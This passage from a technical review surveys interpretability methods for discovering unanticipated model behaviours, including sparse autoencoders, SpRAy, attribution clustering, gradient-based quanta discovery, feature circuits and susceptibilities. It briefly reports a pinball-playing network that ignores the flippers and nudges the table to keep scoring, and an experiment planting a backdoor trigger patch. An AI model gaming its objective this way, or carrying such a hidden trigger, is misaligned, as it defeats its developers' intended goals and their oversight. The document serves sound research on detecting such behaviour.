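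It is also unclear how much of this reflects reasoning and how much reflects wording. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. A language model wrote counterexamples for the remaining features, and none of the features examined this way tracked reasoning reliably.

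Ma and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the sparsity penalty. As a simplified example, suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which has strength 1 in one direction. The reasoning itself varies from text to text, and in a given text it has strength 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. Together, these 100 components have the same squared length as the cue (100 × 0.01 = 1). If all the directions are perpendicular, minimising the SAE objective reduces each value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue's value falls to 0.8 and the other 100 values become zero.

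Ma and colleagues did not test RISE's own features, which come from labelled steps instead of a contrast between two kinds of text. But steering cannot establish that these features represent reflection, because a direction that only made the model write "wait" more often could also produce more steps that look like reflection.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done poorly in several large evaluations. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the original activations. Asking a model to mention a concept also worked better than steering it with an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues, who value SAEs mainly for proposing concepts, point out that all these tasks start with a concept someone has specified. A classifier for such a concept gains nothing from an SAE's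 reconstruction, which contains less information than the original activation.

Their best evidence comes from news headlines. They trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe each feature. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful.

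Another example is a language model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Interventions on the model supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme. This is arguably an unsought finding, since planning ahead was already a named category, although the researchers had picked the task by hand. A case closer to safety concerns the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots: SAE features revealed that raters often preferred toxic responses. Toxicity is on any list of harms, so this too is at most an unsought finding, and it is about the data and not a model. (SAEs can also compare two models' responses, and a variant called a crosscoder compares their internals.)

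Peng and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that individual features are unreliable. Once researchers have identified a candidate concept from a feature, they can label the data for that concept directly and test it without the SAE. A misleading feature then wastes some time but does not lead to a false conclusion. However, this does not help researchers find concepts that the SAE missed.

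### The same data, different features

Comparing two SAEs trained on the same data can indicate how many concepts a single SAE misses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximise total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE.

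The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Rarely active features were the least likely to be shared.

Later studies are more encouraging. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features by choosing the SAE's design carefully. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one run had a match in another about 75% of the time. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation,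 and deleting them barely affected the model's predictions. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so two SAEs may describe the same region with different features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sums of a few basic features, then under certain conditions an SAE of limited size recovers the most common features first, and larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 features had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features.

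Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features, though. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million words and word fragments. With 5 million, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million SAE, but only 2% of the features had a strict match, rising to 29% with 50 million.

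These results conflict less than they appear to. The percentages depend on the model, the SAE's size and the matching rule, but common features are generally stable and rare ones often are not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, reaches the same conclusion. This is a problem for finding unanticipated behaviours, because a dangerous behaviour may be rare. Deleting unstable features has little effect, but this offers limited reassurance because the effect is averaged over ordinary text, where a rare behaviour would barely change the result.

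Training several SAEs improves the odds of finding a given feature, but perhaps not by enough. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if at most 5% of other runs contain a match. At 5%, the chance that none of five new runs contains a match is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and with fourteen runs it is still about half. They also show that pooling features from many runs and keeping the most stable ones gives a more reproducible SAE that reconstructs activations about as well. Anyone searching for rare behaviours would also want to keep the features that appeared in only one run and check each separately.

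## Grouping outputs by the evidence the model relied on

Two outputs can also count as alike if the model relied on the same evidence for both. To compare the evidence, researchers compute an attribution *R*(*x*), which lists how much each part of input *x* contributed to the output. They then measure the distance between two inputs' attributions with ‖*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)‖ or a similar measure.

Attributions leave out differences that later layers don't use. In the earlier example, clustering by activations grouped input A with C, although A and B lead to the same output. If the output equals the second number in each activation vector, the attributions of A, B and C are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so A and B match.

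### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) applies this idea to image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed it to find Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model gets the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task. The term comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

SpRAy has four steps, which researchers apply to one class of images at a time.

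1. Compute a heatmap for each image, using the layer-by-layer attribution described earlier. It has one score per pixel.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same small grid, usually 20 × 20, by adding up the scores in each cell. This makes images of different shapes comparable. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Run spectral clustering on the heatmaps. Two heatmaps get a link of weight 1 if either is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours, and no link otherwise. The researchers set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images.
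4. Look for an eigengap. If there is one, a person looks at the images in each group.

Because the comparison is cell by cell, evidence counts as the same only if it is in roughly the same place. Images with a watermark in the same corner should form a tight group. Images with horses in different parts of the frame probably won't, even if the classifier recognises every horse by its shape.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

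Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, and on the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition in another. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text naming the website that the photograph came from. One of these groups contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, presumably because the tag falls in a different part of the grid.

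About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers edited it out of a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Neither the test scores nor the photographs alone would have revealed this. Spectral clustering of the photographs suggested a single connected group, as did clustering of the neural network's heatmaps. Only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps fell into clearly separate groups.

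Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had found the tag before SpRAy by looking at heatmaps of the same kind of classifier on the same benchmark. They also found that the classifier recognised boats by the water below them. To measure such reliance on surroundings, they divided the average score per pixel outside the object by the average inside it. The ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, where the classifier used water and sky. The two papers come from largely the same team, and the SpRAy paper acknowledges that manual inspection had revealed the tag.

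| Cue | Classifier | Found by hand before 2019? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag, for horses | Fisher vector | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Water, for boats | Fisher vector | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Plain sky, for aeroplanes | Fisher vector | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Hurdles, for horses | Fisher vector | No known report | Candidate |
| Padding at the image border, for aeroplanes | Neural network | No, inspection missed it | Unsought finding |

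The Fisher vector classifier may rely on hurdles to recognise horses, but the evidence outside the heatmaps is ambiguous. Both classifiers recognised a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without. However, the neural network's heatmaps show that it used the horse and rider, not the hurdles, so its higher success rate probably comes from something that accompanies hurdles, such as the pose of a jumping horse. The same could be true of the Fisher vector classifier. Editing the hurdles out of the photographs, as the researchers did with the tag, would be a better test.

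The strongest result concerns image padding. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers' program filled out each photograph by copying the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They noticed it only when SpRAy showed unusually large eigengaps for aeroplanes and a small, separate cluster.

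They then tested the explanation by making the images square in other ways. Mirroring the edges, cropping the photograph and filling the bands with random colours or noise all lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. Plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes. The effect was larger for bands at the top and bottom than at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned this cue from pictures of the sky.

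This evidence does not depend on the clustering, so the behaviour passes the second question in the grading scheme. It counts as an unsought finding rather than a new one because the 2015 paper already had a category for it, "artefactual features". Still, grouping clearly revealed something that careful people had looked at and missed. The practical effect may be modest, since the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

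### A pinball player that ignores the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the behaviour in their work that most resembles a safety problem by inspecting individual heatmaps. The heatmaps for a neural network trained to play the Atari game *Video Pinball* showed that it gave no weight to the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. The nudges were gentle enough to avoid a penalty in the video game, but would soon have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

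They also ran SpRAy on recordings of about 95 seconds from this game and from *Breakout*, in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The *Breakout* groups matched phases of play. One covered the early game, when most of the wall was intact, and another covered the end, after the network had dug a tunnel through the wall and sent the ball above it. Earlier researchers had already described the tunnel strategy, so this is another rediscovery.

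The *Breakout* example also shows how much the groups can depend on the attribution method. During training, the layer-by-layer attributions gave the tunnel increasing weight as the network learned to use it. Gradient maps gave it no weight at any stage, so clustering those maps would have been unlikely to isolate the strategy.

### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can inspect the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) therefore extends SpRAy with a score, τ, that ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into clusters.

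The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for directions in which clusters are far apart compared with their own spread. In one dimension, this amounts to adding up the squared distances from the cluster averages to the overall average, then dividing by the sum of the squared distances from the numbers to their own cluster averages. For example, if 1, 2, 9 and 10 are split into {1, 2} and {9, 10}, the cluster averages are 1.5 and 9.5 and the overall average is 5.5. The first sum is 16 + 16 = 32 and the second is 1, so the ratio is 32. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, split into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the ratio is only 2.

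SpRAy's extended version computes the score on the coordinates that spectral clustering gives each heatmap. It does this for several clusterings of the same class, for example with different numbers of groups, and averages the scores to get τ. This makes τ less dependent on any one choice of *K*.

Anders and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a network on the result. They coloured every image in a separate test set to see whether the network would classify other digits as the one coloured in training. The method's score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. All of these networks except the one for 1 had clearly learned the colour as a shortcut, with accuracy below 30% on the coloured test set. The method missed the network for 8, which often misclassified coloured digits as 8 but had a score close to zero.

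On ImageNet, the researchers checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspicious cue. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, the score was hardly better than chance at picking out the few classes that had one. Some of the lowest-ranked classes did contain suspicious cues, so a low score does not rule them out. The researchers decided what counted as suspicious, so these results partly reflect their judgement.

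The clusters they describe include these:

- "Laptop", the top-ranked class, had many near-copies of one picture of a laptop.
- "Garbage truck" had a cluster with the same watermark.
- "Carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right.
- "Stole", a kind of shawl, had a cluster in which the evidence was the head of a shop mannequin.

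Watermarks were a familiar cue by 2020, and all four examples fit the existing category of accidental dataset features. Each example is an unsought finding if adding or removing the cue changes the classifier's answer, and a candidate otherwise.

Anders and colleagues also computed attributions for the network's intermediate layers, where a feature may depend less on its position in the image. The layer that gave the clearest separation varied by class. It was the input for "laptop" and the fourth layer for "swimming trunks", so someone who checked only the pixel attributions could have missed the cluster in "swimming trunks".

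A separate experiment suggests why activations alone may not be enough. The researchers put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in a training set. In another version, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those as aeroplanes, which creates a backdoor (a hidden trigger that overrides the true content). An existing method that flags images with unusual activations separated the backdoored images from the rest perfectly, but was close to random for the patched aeroplanes.

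An image of an aeroplane with a patch still shows an aeroplane, so its activations need not stand out. The network may also have made little use of the patch, since it could recognise most of these images without it. Anders and colleagues did not report running SpRAy on the same images, so the experiment shows that one activation method failed, but not that attributions would have worked better.

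### Small groups and complicated cues

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Their study mainly compares ways to correct a model that relies on a misleading cue, and does not compare SpRAy with other discovery methods. Four of the five correction methods need to know which group each image belongs to, such as horses with a tag or horses without one. They ran each of these four methods twice, once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy.

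The researchers chose conditions that resemble medical imaging, with scarce training data, a misleading cue that almost always accompanied the class, and very few images that broke the pattern. They found that SpRAy struggles when features are complex or group sizes are severely unequal, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling images by hand. The correction method that worked most consistently, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds altered images to the training data and does not need the groups.

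The difficulty with small groups may come partly from how SpRAy links heatmaps. With 1,000 images, Lapuschkin and colleagues' rule links each heatmap to its seven or so nearest neighbours. A heatmap in a group of five has only four possible neighbours there, so at least three of its links lead outside the group. Even a very distinctive group of that size therefore cannot form a separate piece of the graph.

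Grouping could therefore miss a rare dangerous behaviour. The source tag was easier to find because the same small mark appeared in the same place on a fifth of the images.

### Many answers to one question

Cho and colleagues, whose comparison of embeddings and attributions was discussed earlier, propose clustering a language model's answers to one prompt using both together.

The method first samples up to 500 distinct answers to a prompt. It weights each answer by how likely the model is to give it, computed as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's words or word fragments. An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.

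A second vector, which records the evidence, comes from a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates one step of the network's computation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature active on the prompt, the researchers multiply its activation by the gradient of the model's score for each word of the answer, then average over the answer. A feature therefore has a high value if it raised the model's score for those words.

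The algorithm looks for the clusters that minimise

*H*(*C*) + β<sub>e</sub>*D*<sub>e</sub> + β<sub>a</sub>*D*<sub>a</sub>

*H*(*C*) is the entropy −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>, where *p*<sub>k</sub> is cluster *k*'s share of the total weight. It is zero for a single cluster and grows as the weight spreads over more clusters, so it works as a penalty for complexity.

*D*<sub>e</sub> measures how poorly the clusters summarise meaning. It is the weighted average of the squared distance between each answer's embedding and the average embedding of its cluster. *D*<sub>a</sub> measures how poorly the clusters summarise evidence, but it adds up absolute differences from the cluster's median attributions, so that a few extreme values matter less.

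The two values β<sub>e</sub> = γβ and β<sub>a</sub> = (1 − γ)β set the balance. Raising β produces more clusters, and raising γ gives more weight to meaning.

The algorithm starts with one cluster and considers splitting it. Suppose a cluster with share *p* would divide into parts containing fractions α and 1 − α of its weight. The split goes ahead if

β<sub>e</sub>Δ*D*<sub>e</sub> + β<sub>a</sub>Δ*D*<sub>a</sub> > *p* × [−α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)]

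The left side is the improvement in fit, and the right side is the added entropy. For a cluster that holds everything (*p* = 1), an even split adds 0.69. Splitting off 1% of the weight adds only 0.056, but that is about four times as much relative to the size of the smaller part. A rare kind of answer therefore has to differ more from the rest to get its own cluster. The algorithm also removes a cluster when the entropy saved exceeds the loss of fit. It can settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

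### Does the joint clustering work better?

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, and 300 ambiguous questions, with 500 sampled answers to each. Cho and colleagues compared their method with k-means on meaning alone and on attributions alone, choosing the number of groups to give similar entropy. They scored each result by its mixed distortion, γ*D*<sub>e</sub> + (1 − γ)*D*<sub>a</sub>. The joint method had the lowest score in 94% of the settings. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the averages were:

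| Method | Entropy | *D*<sub>e</sub> (meaning) | *D*<sub>a</sub> (attribution) | Mixed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
| k-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
| k-means on attributions | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the joint method minimises mixed distortion as part of its objective, while k-means minimises something else. The attribution term is also about fifty times as large as the meaning term, so it makes up nearly all of the mixed score even when γ weights the two equally.

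The comparison has another problem. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the joint method left practically all answers in one cluster and had an attribution distortion of 18.85, while k-means on attributions used more than one cluster and had a distortion of 45.08. Dividing answers into more clusters cannot increase their total distance from the cluster medians, so the difference must come from something other than the quality of the groups. The reason is probably that k-means measures distance from cluster averages rather than medians. On another model, Gemma3-4B, the gap was much smaller, and k-means on attributions had the lower distortion in four of nine settings.

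The steering experiments are more informative because they change the model's computation. For each cluster, the researchers took a representative answer and the five or ten features with the largest attributions. They weakened or strengthened those features and recorded how the model's preference for the cluster's answers changed. If the features affect that preference, stronger steering should change it more, in the expected direction.

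On the ambiguous questions, the correlation between steering strength and the change was 0.20 to 0.35 for the joint clusters, depending on the settings, and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. When the features came from a randomly chosen answer in a joint cluster, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.22, so the representative answer seems to capture something the cluster's members share.

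These effects are modest and did not hold in every test. On exam questions, the correlations for Qwen3-8B were close to zero. They were higher for the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 0.31 to 0.52, but with that model a randomly chosen answer worked just as well as the representative one.

### What clustering by meaning misses

One of the prompts was "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" At a coarse setting, the method found three clusters. In the first, the answers named a solo artist and put the song title in bold. In the second, they named a solo artist without the bold title, and in the third, they named a band and described it. The names varied widely within each cluster, and many were made up. Finer settings mostly split the answers further by style, for instance separating answers that listed a band's members from those that described its genre.

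Clustering by meaning would be more likely to group answers that name similar artists. The joint method's clusters suggest that, for this prompt, the features behind an answer had more to do with its form than with the name in it, which the text alone does not reveal. However, the clusters would be little help in checking for false answers, because they do not separate invented names from correct ones.

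The clusters that Cho and colleagues describe reflect differences in formatting, phrasing, hedging and similar features, such as whether an answer mentions the model's knowledge cutoff. None relates to safety, but the prompts were trivia and exam questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method would isolate a dangerous behaviour if one occurred. The researchers also have no systematic way to name the clusters, and one cluster can mix several differences.

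The method is also limited to one prompt at a time. Each attribution belongs to a feature at a particular position in the prompt, so the entries in the vectors for two prompts do not correspond. Finding a behaviour that recurs across many inputs would require a way to match clusters between prompts or a method that groups examples from a whole dataset, as sparse feature circuits do.

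## Grouping predictions by gradients and by susceptibilities

Two predictions can also count as alike if they depend on the same parts of the network. To compare them, each prediction needs a list of how much it depends on each part. The network has the same parts whatever text it processes, so these lists, unlike Cho and colleagues' attributions, can be compared entry by entry across prompts.

Most of the methods here group single predictions. A language model takes a context *x* and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, word fragment or symbol). Each item to be grouped is a context together with the token *y* that followed it in a real document. The loss on that item is −log *p*(*y*|*x*), which is zero if the model gave *y* a probability of 100% and grows as the probability falls.

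### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a language model's abilities consist of discrete skills, which they call quanta. Their method for finding these skills, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, compares the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters for different predictions. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, small changes to that module should affect both losses in similar ways. If it uses different modules, the two gradients should barely overlap.

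1. For each item *i*, compute the gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> = ∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>), where *L* is the loss and θ stands for the parameters.
2. Divide each gradient by its length to get *ĝ*<sub>i</sub>, so that only its direction matters.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, *C*<sub>ij</sub> = *ĝ*<sub>i</sub> · *ĝ*<sub>j</sub>.
4. Convert it to an angular similarity, *Ĉ*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 − arccos(*C*<sub>ij</sub>)/π, which always lies between 0 and 1.
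5. Run spectral clustering on *Ĉ*.

Suppose a network has three parameters, and three predictions have the gradients (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The first two gradients are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.71 and their angular similarity is 0.75. The third is at right angles to both, so its angular similarity to each is 0.5. Unrelated predictions therefore have links of moderate strength, and a group is distinguishable only if the links within it are stronger.

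Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. It has 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They took 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept only those with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of over 90%. They reasoned that there is no mechanism to find behind a wrong prediction, and that easy predictions are more likely to depend on a single skill.

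Many of the 400 clusters, but not all, showed a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for a recognisable reason. A few were more abstract, such as one in which the model continued a numerical sequence and the predicted tokens were different numbers. In a second test, on a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

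In induction, one of the best-documented behaviours of language models, a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" the next time it sees "A". Michaud and colleagues removed tokens that the model could predict this way, partly because these tokens were so common, but also because early experiments suggested that the method had trouble grouping them. A behaviour can therefore be real and frequent without forming a group.

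### Do the groups match the theory?

The theory of quanta predicts how group sizes relate to the fall in loss as models grow. Suppose that the *k*-th most used skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, and that learning a skill lowers the loss by a fixed amount wherever the skill applies. A model that has learned the *n* most used skills then has an excess loss proportional to the sum of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all *k* > *n*, which is about *n*<sup>−α</sup>/α. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the parameter count *N*, the excess loss falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>.

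Six Pythia models of different sizes gave α = 0.083. A seventh, the largest, did not fit the curve, and the researchers left it out. If clusters correspond to skills, this value implies a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24, which means that clusters became about 17 times smaller with each tenfold increase in rank, instead of the predicted 12 times.

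Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but it would also be compatible with many other theories. On an artificial task where they had set the slope to −1.4, the method measured about −1.1, an error of 0.3. They were also free to choose the number of clusters, and they took the slope from the outer edge of many curves, one for each number of clusters.

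If the theory is right, rare behaviours would be hard to find this way. With α = 0.083, the 100th most common skill would account for about five tokens in a random sample of 10,000, and the 1,000th for less than one. Finding rarer skills would take far more data, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of tokens.

The method also assumes that each prediction uses one skill, which its inventors call "likely unrealistic". They compared the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. If a token depended on one skill, its loss should drop sharply at the size where models acquire that skill. Some tokens showed this pattern, but for most the loss improved at several sizes. If a token relies equally on two skills whose gradients are at right angles, its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of theirs, and a partition has to put the token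 in one skill's group or in a group of its own.

### Circuits for thousands of groups

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that starts from groups like these and looks for the circuit behind each one, without anyone having to name the behaviour first. They define a circuit as a set of SAE features, and the connections between them, that contribute strongly to a behaviour.

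They used Pythia-70M and tried clustering several kinds of vector, including activations, SAE features and gradients. For gradients, they increased the sample to 100,000 tokens. Spectral clustering was impractical at that size, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and ran k-means instead.

For each cluster, they then estimated how much every feature mattered. The effect of a feature *a* on a prediction is

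*m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*)

where *m* is the loss. A large positive value means that the prediction gets much worse without the feature. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so they approximated the effects from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. They added up each feature's effects over all positions in a text, averaged over the texts in the cluster, and kept the features above a threshold. Because of the adding up, one circuit can describe texts of different lengths and layouts.

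This produced thousands of circuits, and the two that the paper describes in most detail show that a coherent group can involve more than one mechanism. Cluster 382 contains continuations of number sequences. Its circuit combines general succession features, which promote the next number or letter, with narrow induction features, such as one that detects "A3 … A" and copies information from the 3. Together they lead to the prediction "4".

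Cluster 475 contains predictions of "to" before a verb. Two mechanisms produce these predictions. One detects words that an infinitive can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and the other detects the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Someone who read only the cluster's examples would probably have described one behaviour.

Induction and succession are both rediscoveries, since earlier researchers had studied each in detail using data collected for the purpose. Marks and colleagues present them as a sign that the pipeline works. They had excluded any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, but this filter does not catch "A3 … A4", because "A4" has not occurred before. This is presumably why induction still appeared in the results. The narrow induction features may be a new detail of a known mechanism, but they have no obvious relevance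 to safety.

They call evaluating the clusters and their circuits an important open problem. Their quantitative tests used grammar tasks specified in advance. On those tasks, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half of it took around 1,500 neurons.

The paper's most safety-relevant experiment did not use the clusters. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer perfectly. The resulting circuit had 67 features. A person read them all and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, many because they detected pronouns or names. Switching those off raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. It is encouraging that the person did not need a list of suspected biases, but the researchers had created the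 bias through their choice of training data, and gender bias is one of the first things most people would check for.

### Susceptibilities

A gradient describes the effect of infinitely small changes to the parameters. Susceptibilities measure something similar over a wider region around the trained network. They also reduce the millions of entries per prediction to a few dozen, one for each component of the network. Here the components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

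The sampling procedure makes many small random changes to the weights, favouring settings where the loss stays low. For a component *C*, let φ<sub>C</sub> be the rise in the model's average loss when only the weights in *C* change. Let ℓ<sub>xy</sub> be the loss on one item and *L* the average loss over all items. The susceptibility is

χ<sub>xy</sub><sup>C</sup> = −Cov[φ<sub>C</sub>, ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − *L*]

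Suppose three sampled settings of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If an item depends heavily on this head, the gap between its loss and the average might grow by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance between these two sets of changes is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. If an item does not depend on the head, its loss stays constant while the average rises, so the gap changes by 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and the susceptibility is about +0.007. The full vector, with one such number per head, shows which heads the prediction depends on more or less than the average prediction does.

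The name comes from physics, where a susceptibility is a system's response to a small push. Here the push is a slight increase in one item's share of the data, which changes the average loss from *L* to *L* + ε(ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − *L*). The sampling procedure visits network weights with a probability that falls exponentially with the average loss, so differentiating the expected value of φ<sub>C</sub> with respect to ε gives −Cov[φ<sub>C</sub>, ℓ<sub>xy</sub> − *L*] times a constant. The covariance therefore measures, without retraining the network, how the component would respond to that increase.

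*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the measure for language models and applied it to one with 3 million parameters. The strongest pattern in the susceptibilities concerned where words begin and end. In another rediscovery, the next strongest pattern separated word endings from induction and picked out the heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked how the susceptibilities changed over training. The induction circuit appeared again, along with a structure for counting spaces and other spacing tokens, which the paper describes as previously unknown and calls the "spacing fin". The behaviour is harmless, but it is one of the better candidates for a new finding among results of this kind. Development was broadly similar across training runs with different random seeds. However, those runs all use the same measurement,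 so it would be more convincing to intervene on the heads involved and check whether the model loses track of spacing.

### Why similar predictions land together

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Spectroscopy* that susceptibility vectors form groups because tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons produce similar responses. To make "similar reasons" precise, they treat the probabilities of every continuation in every context as a large table and use singular value decomposition to split it into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations.

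Suppose three equally common contexts all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and each follows the third half the time. The decomposition gives two modes. One covers what the contexts share, namely that either continuation can follow a full stop. The other contrasts capitalised words with new lines. Its weights for the first two contexts have opposite signs, and its weight for the third is zero because that context favours neither continuation.

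Gordon and colleagues prove that the susceptibility vector is a weighted sum over pairs of such patterns:

χ<sub>xy</sub> = Σ *s*<sub>αβ</sub>(*xy*) χ<sub>αβ</sub> − χ̄

The weight *s*<sub>αβ</sub>(*xy*) depends only on the text and measures how much context pattern α and continuation pattern β account for *y* following *x*. The vector χ<sub>αβ</sub> is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ is the same for every item. If two items have similar weights, their susceptibility vectors must be similar.

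The formula also implies that the groups cannot separate two items that differ only in a pattern the model does not respond to, however different the items look to a reader. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because nobody knows the true probabilities of all possible continuations. So although the formula is a theorem, the claim that a particular cluster reflects a particular mode is a hypothesis.

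### Clustering by conductance

Gordon and colleagues find the clusters by linking each item to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer items, and looking for sets with low conductance. The conductance of a set is the total weight of the links that leave it, divided by the total degree of the items inside or outside it, whichever is smaller. In the earlier chain of four inputs with a weak link in the middle, the set {1, 2} has a conductance of 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. The set {2, 3}, which both strong links leave, has a conductance of 1, the highest possible value.

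The algorithm searches from one item at a time.

1. Pick a random item that no earlier search has used up.
2. Simulate a random walk along the links that returns to the starting item with a probability of 0.1% at each step. Rank items by how often the walk visits them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point that gives the set with the lowest conductance.
4. If the set contains over 99% of the ranked items, the search has landed in the dense middle of the data, so set those items aside. If it contains fewer than 20 items, discard the starting item as isolated. Otherwise, record a cluster.
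5. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of items remain.

Like HDBSCAN, this algorithm leaves some items ungrouped and sets a minimum group size. The minimum of 20 is low for a dataset of 780,000 items, which helps in finding rare behaviours. The larger risk is probably that the algorithm misses a rare behaviour in the dense middle, where it does not search for structure.

### The 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

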